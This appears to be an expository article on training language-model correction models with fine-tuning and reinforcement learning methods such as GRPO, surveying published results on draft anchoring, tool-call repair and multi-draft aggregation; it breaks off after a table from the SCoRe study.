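# Training correction models with reinforcement learning to refine language-model responses

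## Drafts, corrections and reinforcement learning

A language model can make a mistake partway through an answer and carry it to the end. A correction model reads the question and the finished answer, then writes a new answer that should be better. An ordinary model will try to do this when prompted, but often does it poorly. Researchers have trained models specifically to correct answers since at least 2022. Much of the recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many corrections and training makes the ones that turn out right more likely.

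Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It answers that 33 are divisible by 3, 20 are divisible by 5, and 6 (the multiples of 15) are divisible by both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 49. The method is right, but the model made an arithmetic error in the last step. A second model receives the question and this answer, keeps the three counts, redoes the sum and writes 47. If the second model then runs again on the question and its own answer, it can't improve on 47, but it might change it to a wrong number.

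The model that wrote 49 is the generator, and its answer is the draft. The model that rewrote the draft is the corrector, though many researchers call it a refiner. A round is one pass in which a corrected answer replaces a draft. The example has two rounds, and the draft in the second is the corrector's 47. Some systems add a critic, which comments on a draft ("check the last sum") but does not rewrite it. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the draft, any critiques and all corrections.

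*Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) puts the arrangement into one line of probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · pθ(y | y₀, x), summing over all possible drafts y₀

Here x is the question, p₀ is the generator's distribution over drafts, and pθ is the corrector's distribution over new answers, with θ standing for the corrector's adjustable parameters. Nobody computes the sum in practice. One draws a draft from the generator and then a correction from the corrector. Repeating the second step gives the loop:

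y(t+1) ~ pθ( · | x, y(t), f(t) )

Here ~ means "drawn from", y(0) is the generator's draft, and f(t) is optional feedback on draft y(t). *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) defines the critic as whatever produces that feedback from a question and an answer. The critic may be the model that wrote the answer, another model, or a tool such as a code interpreter. Its feedback may be a number or a written comment. A number is easy to use in training but gives little detail about the fault.

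Because the generator and the corrector are separate terms, a developer can train one without changing the other, and they can differ in size. In the 2022 paper, even a corrector much smaller than its generator improved results. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) lists refinement alongside three other ways of using extra computation on a question: chaining several model calls, sampling many answers in parallel, and searching step by step.

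### Is correcting easier than answering?

In the example it clearly is, because the generator had done nearly all the work and only one sum remained. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) repeats the general argument that the generator only has to supply a reasonable first attempt and the corrector learns to fix the remaining errors, so neither has to solve the whole task in one pass.

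But if the generator had forgotten the overlap and written 33 + 20 = 53, every line of arithmetic would be correct. A corrector that checks the draft line by line would find nothing to fix, so the draft would anchor it to the error. A model starting from scratch might well remember the multiples of 15.

Several experiments measure this pull. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code models up to eight retries on programming tasks they had failed. Some retries started again from the original prompt, while others also showed the model its failed program and said only that it was wrong. After the retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved 74.9% of all tasks when it started afresh and 68.8% when it saw its failed program. Adding the test output did not change the second figure. Seeing the failed program hurt performance because the models often copied it. Between 33%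 and 68% of retries were near-copies of the previous attempt when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found that seeing their own failed attempt at a problem made small models worse at solving it, and that the extra text alone did not explain the harm. The tests used formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof. Adding a model's own failed proof to a prompt that already announced the failure cut the number of theorems solved from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover and from 33 to 18 for a Qwen model, though the Qwen result narrowly missed significance after adjustment for multiple tests. When the added text was instead a failed proof of a different theorem, the models solved 33 and 42 theorems, respectively.

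Wrong drafts also make larger reasoning models less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 tasks, using questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They compared answers written from scratch with answers written after the model was shown a wrong draft and told to verify it first. The wrong draft typically reduced accuracy by 10% to 20%. On ten questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those questions, but fell by about six points on a set from the following year's competition.

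The same team studied the structure of the errors using the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. Each expression can be represented as a tree, so one can measure the difference between two expressions by counting the edits that turn one into the other. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without a draft. Stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy on most of the benchmarks.

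These results are strong evidence against giving a wrong draft to a model that has not been trained to correct it. They do not settle whether correction is worthwhile, because every draft in the main comparisons was wrong. Real drafts are often right, and Cheng and colleagues found that including right drafts in the prompt generally helps. Verma also found that the penalty shrank as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. The trend is based on only six model configurations, but it makes sense because a better model's wrong drafts are better starting points.

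### From prompting to training

The best-known early attempt, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), used no training. A single model wrote an answer, commented on it and used the comment to rewrite it, for several rounds. The method did well on tasks such as writing dialogue responses and changing the sentiment of a text. It did not do well on grade-school maths, which Madaan and colleagues explained by saying "It's hard to spot mistakes!" Maths scores improved only when the feedback came from the answer key, which deployed systems don't have.

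The problem persisted in stronger models. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on five puzzle and maths tasks with models from 2024 and early 2025. Average accuracy went from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini, and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. A prompted corrector can fail as badly by changing right answers as by missing errors. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 corrected wrong answers on 5% of all the puzzles but spoiled right answers on 38%, so its accuracy dropped from 85% to 52%.

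Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Researchers increasingly trained models to correct themselves, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Learning from stored examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these. The developer collects inputs paired with good outputs and adjusts the model to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the good output more probable. For a corrector, the input is a question and a draft, and the output is a good correction.

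Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate example outputs for 40,000 wrong drafts and 40,000 right ones. The examples rejected each wrong draft and solved the problem from scratch, but reused the answer from each right draft. Training raised the model's accuracy when shown a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME questions, still below the 52% the original model reached with no draft. Accuracy barely changed on the 2025 questions. The trained model also became worse at using right drafts, because imitation had taught it to start over even when it should not have.

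Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adds examples of what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred (y⁺) and one not (y⁻). For a corrector these could be a right and a wrong correction of the same draft. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the pairs, is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

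where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy, x is the whole input, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the reference copy holds the model back. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

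The drawback of stored outputs is that they usually come from an earlier version of the model and resemble its current outputs less as training proceeds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled continually from the model as it changed. The two methods performed about equally well early on, but continual sampling did clearly better later.

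### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning normally samples from the model as it changes during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The response receives a numerical reward, and an update makes highly rewarded responses more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an answer key, meaning a reference answer or a set of tests that a program uses to mark a response right or wrong. In the example above, a correction ending in 47 gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

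A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it is an achievement from which the model should learn a good deal. An older method, PPO, handles this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

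A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a correction copies three counts correctly but gets the final sum wrong, training makes the correct lines less likely along with the wrong one. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

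Suppose the corrector writes eight corrections of one draft and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right correction gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Other splits give the following values.

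| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

Responses with the rarer outcome in a group get larger advantages, but there are fewer of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the group's update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average directions that favour the right and wrong responses. An evenly split group therefore carries the most weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. When two of eight responses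 are right, its advantages are +0.75 for the right responses and −0.25 for the wrong ones.

The first row of the table shows the group in which all eight responses are wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Their formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes each advantage exactly 0 instead of an undefined 0/0. The rewards then contribute nothing to the update, so the model learns nothing from its eight failures. The rewards also contribute nothing when every response in a group is right.

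Silent groups are common. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a 5% success rate and groups of eight, that is about 66%, nearly all of it from all-wrong groups. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with solve rates recorded for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of prompts would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64.

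A corrector's prompt consists of both the question and the draft, so anchoring on the draft harms training as well as use. If a draft leads all eight corrections into the same mistake, the group is all wrong and gives no training signal, so the corrector learns nothing from the draft it most needs to learn to escape. DAPO discards groups that give no signal and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used a toy policy in place of a language model, DAPO was the fastest of the three methods at raising success on the hardest prompts, but it needed 3.5 times the sampling. Resampling cannot help with drafts that the corrector never gets right, and for those, some methods draw a training signal from the wrong answers.

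## Training a separate corrector for a fixed generator

The simplest way to apply GRPO to correction is to leave the generator unchanged and train a second model to repair its drafts. The draft is part of the corrector's prompt, so a developer can use the same training software as for ordinary question answering. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions that have an answer key, and sample one or more drafts for each from the generator.
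2. Put each question and its draft (or drafts) into a prompt that asks for a better answer.
3. Sample a group of corrections from the corrector, for example eight per prompt.
4. Mark each correction against the answer key and compute the advantages within the group.
5. Update the corrector's weights, and return to step 3 with new prompts.

In the notation used earlier, training maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(y) ], with y₀ ~ p₀( · | x) and y ~ pθ( · | x, y₀)

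where E is the average over questions, drafts and corrections, and r(y) is the reward for correction y. Because training changes only the corrector, the developer can sample all the drafts once and store them, but has to sample the corrections afresh as the corrector changes. The stored drafts stay representative because the same generator will write the drafts after training. This holds only for the first round. In a second round the draft is the corrector's own output, which may look quite different from anything in its training prompts.

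A separate corrector suits a developer who cannot train the generator, usually because another company owns it and offers access only through an API. It also suits someone who runs many generators and would rather maintain one corrector than fine-tune every generator.

The obvious drawback of a separate corrector is having to run a second model. Jiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation Refiner*, timed a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector on its own GPU. It lengthened one test from 76 to 116 minutes when the generator was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 353 to 421 minutes when it was Qwen3-8B, which spends much longer on its own answers. Replacing the generator also creates a problem, because the new one makes different mistakes. The developer must either collect new drafts and retrain the corrector, or rely on the old corrector to handle them.

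### Self-corrective learning

*Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, which predates GRPO, trains the corrector to imitate examples that it finds itself. Training starts with a pool of generator outputs for each question, and a value function v scores every output. For maths problems, which the models solved by writing short programs, v is 1 if the program prints the right answer and 0 otherwise.

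The algorithm then pairs outputs for the same question whenever one has a higher value than the other. The worse output y plays the draft and the better one y′ plays the target. It samples these value-improving pairs with probability

P(x, y, y′) ∝ exp( α·[v(y′) − v(y)] + β·s(y, y′) )

where s measures how similar the two outputs are, and α and β set the weight of improvement and similarity. With right-or-wrong values, every pair improves by exactly 1, so only similarity distinguishes the possible targets for a draft. For the draft that ended in 33 + 20 − 6 = 49, the rule would favour a target that keeps the three counts and changes the sum over one that lists all 47 numbers. This teaches the corrector to edit, whereas the training examples of Cheng and colleagues taught it to discard wrong drafts and start again.

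The corrector learns by supervised fine-tuning to write y′ when given x and y. It then writes new corrections of outputs in the pool. These are scored and added to the pool, and the cycle repeats. A failed correction can still be useful later as a draft.

In the maths experiments, the generator and the corrector were both GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion parameters. Correcting every draft once raised accuracy from 60.0% to 98.3% on MultiArith, which contains simple word problems, and from 8.6% to 21.3% on the harder GSM8K. On a mixture of four arithmetic datasets, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 62.4% when the pairs no longer had to improve in value, and from 78.2% to 73.5% when the corrector learned only from the generator's outputs and not also from its own. Sampling the improving pairs uniformly lowered accuracy by just one point, so the preference for similar targets had little effect here.

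The same corrector could also repair drafts from a much larger model. After training on GPT-Neo drafts, it raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 84.9% to 90.9% on the mixture and from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K. Training on that GPT-3 model's own drafts raised accuracy only slightly further, to 92.8% and 45.9%. A corrector may therefore remain useful after a change of generator.

However, these transfer figures depend on the answer key. The corrector received only the drafts that the key had marked wrong, so it could not spoil a correct one. For GPT-Neo's own drafts on GSM8K, accuracy was 24.2% when the corrector received only wrong drafts and 21.3% when it received them all. The difference of about 3 points comes from correct drafts that it spoiled, about a third of the 8.6% that were correct to begin with. If it had spoiled GPT-3's correct drafts at the same rate, it would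 have lost about 13 points and gained 8. The same calculation for the mixture also gives a net loss. The corrector may well have spoiled a smaller share of GPT-3's correct drafts, but the experiment does not show that it would have helped without the key.

The evidence from reducing toxic language is better on this point because the corrector rewrote every output. Without correction, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 18.2% of prompts. A corrector trained on GPT-2 text reduced that share to 2.5%. However, the same automatic toxicity score was used for both training and testing, which weakens this evidence.

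Later correctors were also separate from the generator but were trained differently. LMCor (Vernikos et al., 2023) is a small model trained by supervised fine-tuning to rewrite a large model's outputs, and it can combine several drafts into one answer. Aligner uses a small corrector to make answers more helpful and less harmful, qualities that can't be checked against an answer key.

### Repairing tool calls with reinforcement learning

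A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes for another program, such as a search engine or a calendar. It names a function and supplies the parameters. A missing bracket or a misspelt parameter can make it fail. Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, to repair faulty calls. The resulting model, Invocation Refiner, reads the list of tools, the user's request and the generator's whole output, including its reasoning, and writes the corrected calls.

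Most of its training drafts contained deliberate errors. Five Qwen3 and Llama models answered each task and then, as instructed, damaged the answer by breaking the format, changing the name of a tool or parameter, or changing a parameter's value. This produced 2,250 faulty drafts. Another 450 drafts were correct calls that the corrector should leave alone. For the last 2,000, a model scrambled chains of calls in which one tool needs another's output, and half of these drafts listed only the tools' names. Deliberate errors are easy to collect but may differ from the ones that generators make by accident.

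The reward gives partial credit for the format, the tools, the parameters and, where it matters, the order. A correction that scores below its draft receives the lowest possible reward. Jiao and colleagues trained the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose corrections all receive the same reward, using 16 corrections per prompt. Training took six hours on four GPUs. For comparison, they trained a version with supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

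They attached both correctors to eight generators, none of which they retrained. The table gives the results on API-Bank, a benchmark that counts an answer as correct only if its tool calls match the reference exactly.

| Generator | No correction | Supervised corrector | RL corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6% | 61.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.1% | 66.3% | 70.2% |
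| ToolACE-2-8B | 60.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Hammer2.0-7B | 70.7% | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

The corrector trained with reinforcement learning (RL) helped every generator, including Hammer and ToolACE, which were already specialised for tool use. The supervised version made two of them worse. It did far more damage on the simplest tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 71.9% to 28.5%, while the RL version raised it to 72.5%. Jiao and colleagues attribute this damage to overfitting, saying that the supervised corrector learned the formats of its training examples and imposed them on tasks that required others.

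Some of the benefit comes from better formatting. On a test built from questions about celebrities' births, Qwen2.5-3B named the right tools 54% of the time but never produced a fully correct call, because it could not keep to the required format. After correction, 48% of its calls were fully correct. The corrector also improved the choice of tools, raising the share of calls with the right ones to 80%. Adding a second model does not by itself explain the gains, since an untrained Qwen3-1.7B in the same role cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this test from 80% to 57%, whereas the trained corrector raised it to 87%.

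The experiments don't show how much the drafts contribute. The scores in the table range from 41% to 71% before correction but only from 64% to 74% afterwards, as one would expect if the corrector were producing many of the calls without relying on the drafts. Training the same small model to make tool calls without a draft would have settled the question, but Jiao and colleagues did not do this.

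The corrector also helped GPT-5.2, a far stronger generator than any whose errors it was trained on, but only on some tasks. It raised GPT-5.2's scores by 4 to 8 points in all eight single-turn categories of the Berkeley leaderboard. In multi-turn conversations, it lowered accuracy in all four categories, with a drop from 54.5% to 38.0% in the basic one. ToolACE-2-8B, which is also good at multi-turn conversations, fell from 49.0% to 39.0%. Weaker generators mostly improved on the same tasks. For example, Qwen3-14B rose from 16.5% to 33.0% in the basic category.

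Jiao and colleagues attribute the losses to the training data, which contained no complex multi-turn conversations. The corrector was rewarded for leaving correct calls alone, but evidently did not learn to do so on kinds of tasks missing from its training. A better generator also produces more correct drafts that the corrector can make wrong. Anyone who attaches an existing corrector to a new generator should therefore measure the right-to-wrong rate on each kind of task, since an overall average could hide a loss of this size.

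### Reading several drafts at once

A corrector that sees several draft answers to the same question can look for errors where they disagree, whereas a corrector that sees only one draft has nothing to compare it with. The usual way to combine drafts is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. It requires no additional model, but it fails when most of the drafts are wrong in the same way.

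Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a corrector called AggLM to do better. Its training maximises

E[ 1{ŷ = y*} ], with y₁, …, yₘ ~ p₀( · | x) and ŷ ~ pθ( · | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

where y* is the reference answer and 1{ŷ = y*} is 1 when the corrector's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The m drafts are independent samples from the fixed generator. In the main experiment m was 8, and both the generator and the corrector started as Qwen3-1.7B. The team sampled 128 answers to each of about 40,000 maths problems, divided them into 16 sets of eight, and trained the corrector with GRPO.

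The choice of sets mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. Averaged over four test sets, the untrained model scored 41.5%, and the results after training were as follows.

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
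| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |

Training only on hard sets achieved almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues point out that rewards are sparse there, and many GRPO groups must have contained only wrong answers. Too many easy sets also weaken training, because copying the majority is enough to earn the reward. Between 5 and 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones worked about equally well, so a developer need not tune the ratio precisely. There is also little need for so many drafts, since training with two sets per problem instead of 16 gave an average of 46.3%.

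The team tested AggLM on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. They also gave it drafts from two sources not used in its training. These were the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, a setting that makes the model answer without first reasoning at length. The table shows averages over the four competitions, with eight drafts per question.

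| Source of drafts | One draft | Majority vote | Untrained corrector | AggLM | At least one draft right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 33.0% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 57.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 7.9% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.9% |

AggLM beat majority voting in each of the 12 combinations of draft source and competition. It also beat using reward models with up to 72 billion parameters to pick the best draft or weight the votes. On three of the four competitions, AggLM with eight drafts did better than a majority vote over sixteen. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the direction is consistent.

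The Qwen3-8B results are the most useful for judging transfer. A 1.7-billion-parameter corrector improved on voting among drafts from a model nearly five times its size. The model it was trained from solves only about a third of these problems by itself, so the corrector must have taken most of its right answers from the drafts. Its advantage over voting was under one point on AIME 2024 and more than eight on HMMT 2024, where the larger model's drafts were right less often. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with their original drafts, where AggLM gained most over voting when the drafts disagreed and only matched it when nearly all of them gave the same answer.

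In the last row of the table, the untrained corrector was already six points better than voting, and training it with AggLM added only about one more. Correcting eight weak drafts gave 19.9%, but a single answer from the same Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on gave 33.0%. If a developer can use thinking mode, it makes more sense to do that than to correct the weak drafts.

### Choosing a right draft or composing a new answer

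A corrector given several drafts can succeed by choosing a right answer among them or by working out one that none of them contains. The second ability is more valuable because voting and ranking can only select from the answers already in the drafts. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of success together.

In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated them by counting how many drafts were right. In their method, Generative Self-Refinement, one 7-billion-parameter model writes four drafts and then corrects them, having learned both tasks by imitating a larger model. Although the method uses neither a separate corrector nor reinforcement learning, the counts are still the clearest evidence on what a trained corrector does with its drafts. These are the results on AIME 2024.

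| Right drafts out of 4 | Cases | Cases corrected to a right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260 | 260 | 100% |
| 3 | 156 | 152 | 97.4% |
| 2 | 144 | 129 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 128 | 77 | 60.2% |
| 0 | 272 | 16 | 5.9% |

When one draft was correct, the model reached the right answer in 60.2% of cases, compared with 18.8% for majority voting. When none was correct, the model still succeeded in 5.9% of cases, whereas majority voting cannot succeed. Across all five maths benchmarks in the study, the model succeeded in 53.0% of cases with one correct draft and 4.6% with none.

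The table can be used to work out how much choosing and composing each contributed. At least one draft was right in 71.7% of cases, which is the score a model would get by always choosing perfectly and never composing. The model failed in 70 cases that included a right draft, which lowered its score by 7.3 points. It found a right answer in 16 cases without one, which added 1.7 points and brought it to its actual score of 66.0%. Even if all 16 of those successes count as composing, perfect choice among the drafts would have added over four times as much as composing did.

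In one of the 16 cases, the model composed a correct solution although all four drafts were wrong. The task was to find the product of two sides of a triangle, given the radii of its inscribed and circumscribed circles and one further condition. The model tested the first answer, 384, by assuming the right angle that would produce it, and found that this contradicted the condition. It then kept the trigonometric values that another draft had derived correctly, dropped the step where that draft got stuck, and used a different identity to reach the correct answer, 468.

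In this case the wrong draft contained something useful. The 5.9% rate does not show that wrong drafts are useful in general, because a fresh answer would sometimes have been right too. If the model solves a certain question one time in five, four drafts will all be wrong 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a fifth attempt from scratch will still succeed one time in five. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a fifth draft was right in these 272 cases, so the wrong drafts may have done more harm than good. Over the whole benchmark, adding the fifth draft to a majority vote gave 60.7%, compared with 66.0% from correction.

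The training data put extra weight on sets in which every draft was wrong, so that the model would have to do more than choose among the drafts. Before training, the same model's corrections averaged 39.4% over the five benchmarks, the same as a majority vote. After training, they averaged 73.6%, against 70.5% for the vote.

The skill also seems to depend little on which model made the mistakes used in training. Wang and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on sets of drafts written by a 7-billion-parameter model. When the larger models corrected their own drafts on AIME 2024, they scored 68.1% and 75.2% respectively. The 14-billion-parameter model's score was 11 points higher than its majority vote. AggLM's results with Qwen3-8B drafts show the same when the corrector stays small and the generator changes.

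### Training for one round and running several

A corrector that reads several drafts can also produce several corrections, which can serve as the drafts for another round. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained models for a single round and ran three rounds at test time. Each round sampled a new pool of answers from prompts that contained the previous pool.

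ParaGator trains one model to write drafts and to combine them, using new samples for both tasks. The ParaGator paper compares this method with AggLM-style training, which uses stored drafts and rewards only the combined answer. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Drafts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
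| None | 15.5% | 14.3% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Answering only | 24.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% | 28.1% |
| Combining stored drafts only | 19.7% | 25.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 34.0% |

Every round made the answers worse without training, but after training for one round, every additional round improved them. This was true even with stored drafts, although from the second round on the model was reading its own combined answers, which had not been in its training prompts.

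Two other teams report results that fit this. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models that learn to revise a harness, the instructions and code around a language model. Training on a sequence of revisions, with a reward after each, was no better overall than training on single revisions. On reasoning puzzles, it did better on questions in the standard format but worse on questions in varied formats. On question answering, the final scores were almost identical. Models trained only on single revisions still improved their harnesses over successive rounds.

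The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model that is likewise trained on the first round of combining and runs several rounds at test time. Its developers build many of the training examples from existing reasoning traces instead of sampling new drafts. In each round, the model sees only the last part of each earlier trace, up to a fixed number of tokens. This cap keeps longer reasoning from lengthening the next prompt and reducing the number of drafts that fit in it.

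This saves considerable computation. Training on whole sequences of rounds means generating every earlier round before the corrector can train on the later ones, and so far there is little evidence that the extra computation is worthwhile. The evidence comes mainly from maths, puzzles and question answering, and the longest of these tests ran for ten rounds.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the first set of drafts limits how much repeated rounds can improve accuracy. In their tests of two Qwen3-4B models without further training, accuracy after repeated rounds never exceeded the share of questions for which at least one of four first drafts was right. They conclude that the models could not construct correct answers from incorrect drafts.

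Their later results do not entirely support this ceiling. The model trained only to combine stored drafts reached 31.5% after three rounds, although at least one of four first drafts was right on only 27.4% of questions. The later rounds may have drawn indirectly on more than four first drafts, or the trained model may have composed some right answers itself. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the ceiling is sensible to expect for an untrained corrector, and training can apparently raise it.

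Aggarwal and colleagues also object to keeping the generator fixed, arguing that a corrector trained on stored drafts receives different drafts in use. This is true of their own comparison, where the same weights wrote and combined the drafts, so training the model to combine drafts also changed the drafts it wrote. The objection applies less well when the generator is actually frozen, because the stored drafts then match the ones the corrector receives in its first round.

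Their stronger argument is that keeping the generator fixed loses the improvement from training it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on science and maths questions and tested it on PrincipiaBench, whose answers are mathematical expressions such as equations and matrices. With one round of combining drafts, accuracy was 48.8% with no further training, 52.2% after training only on combining stored drafts, 57.1% after training only on answering, and 58.7% after training on both. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from better drafts.

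With Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths, training on answering did slightly better after one round, but training on combining did better after two and three. The study did not test a separate corrector trained on the drafts of a generator that had already had reinforcement learning, a setup many developers would consider. Someone who can train the generator should probably do that first, then check whether a corrector still adds enough to justify a second model.

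## Choosing the drafts and the reward

Training a corrector requires deciding which drafts to put in its prompts and what to reward. Stored drafts suit a frozen generator and a single round of correction. They work less well when one model writes both the draft and the correction, because every training update also changes the drafts that model writes.

### Stored drafts go out of date

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on corrections of answers it had written to maths problems before training. As training went on, they tested how well it corrected these old drafts and new ones it wrote. It became better at correcting old drafts, and slightly better even on questions held out of training, but substantially worse at correcting its new drafts.

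A test that uses stored drafts can hide this problem. The same team fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro to correct programs. Fine-tuning raised its repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8% on faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. But when the fine-tuned model corrected its own programs on the HumanEval benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The remedy is to train on drafts from the current version of the model, known as on-policy drafts. This takes more compute, because each training step has to generate drafts as well as corrections. Stored drafts can still be a useful supplement. In part of their work, Kumar and colleagues added some from the original model and found that this could help substantially when training data was limited.

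The choice of questions also affects the drafts. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) keeps a question only if the starting model's accuracy on it falls within a set range. Very easy questions produce few errors to correct, and the corrector rarely finds a right answer to very hard ones.

### SCoRe and the collapse into copying

Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which trains one model to answer a question twice. Between the two answers, the model receives a fixed instruction saying that the solution might contain an error. The model isn't told whether it does, and the same is true in *ThinkTwice* (2026), a later method that also trains one model to both draft and correct. Below, r₁ is the reward for the draft and r₂ the reward for the correction, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

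The team first tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. In one, which followed an earlier method called STaR, they sampled pairs of first and second answers, fine-tuned the model on those that went from wrong to right, and repeated the cycle three times. In the other, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong drafts with right answers to the same question, much as self-corrective learning does, but without a separate corrector. They also tried both methods with added examples in which a right answer followed a right draft.

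The table gives the results on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The last two columns are shares of all problems, so they are smaller than the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
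| STaR with right drafts added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right drafts added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
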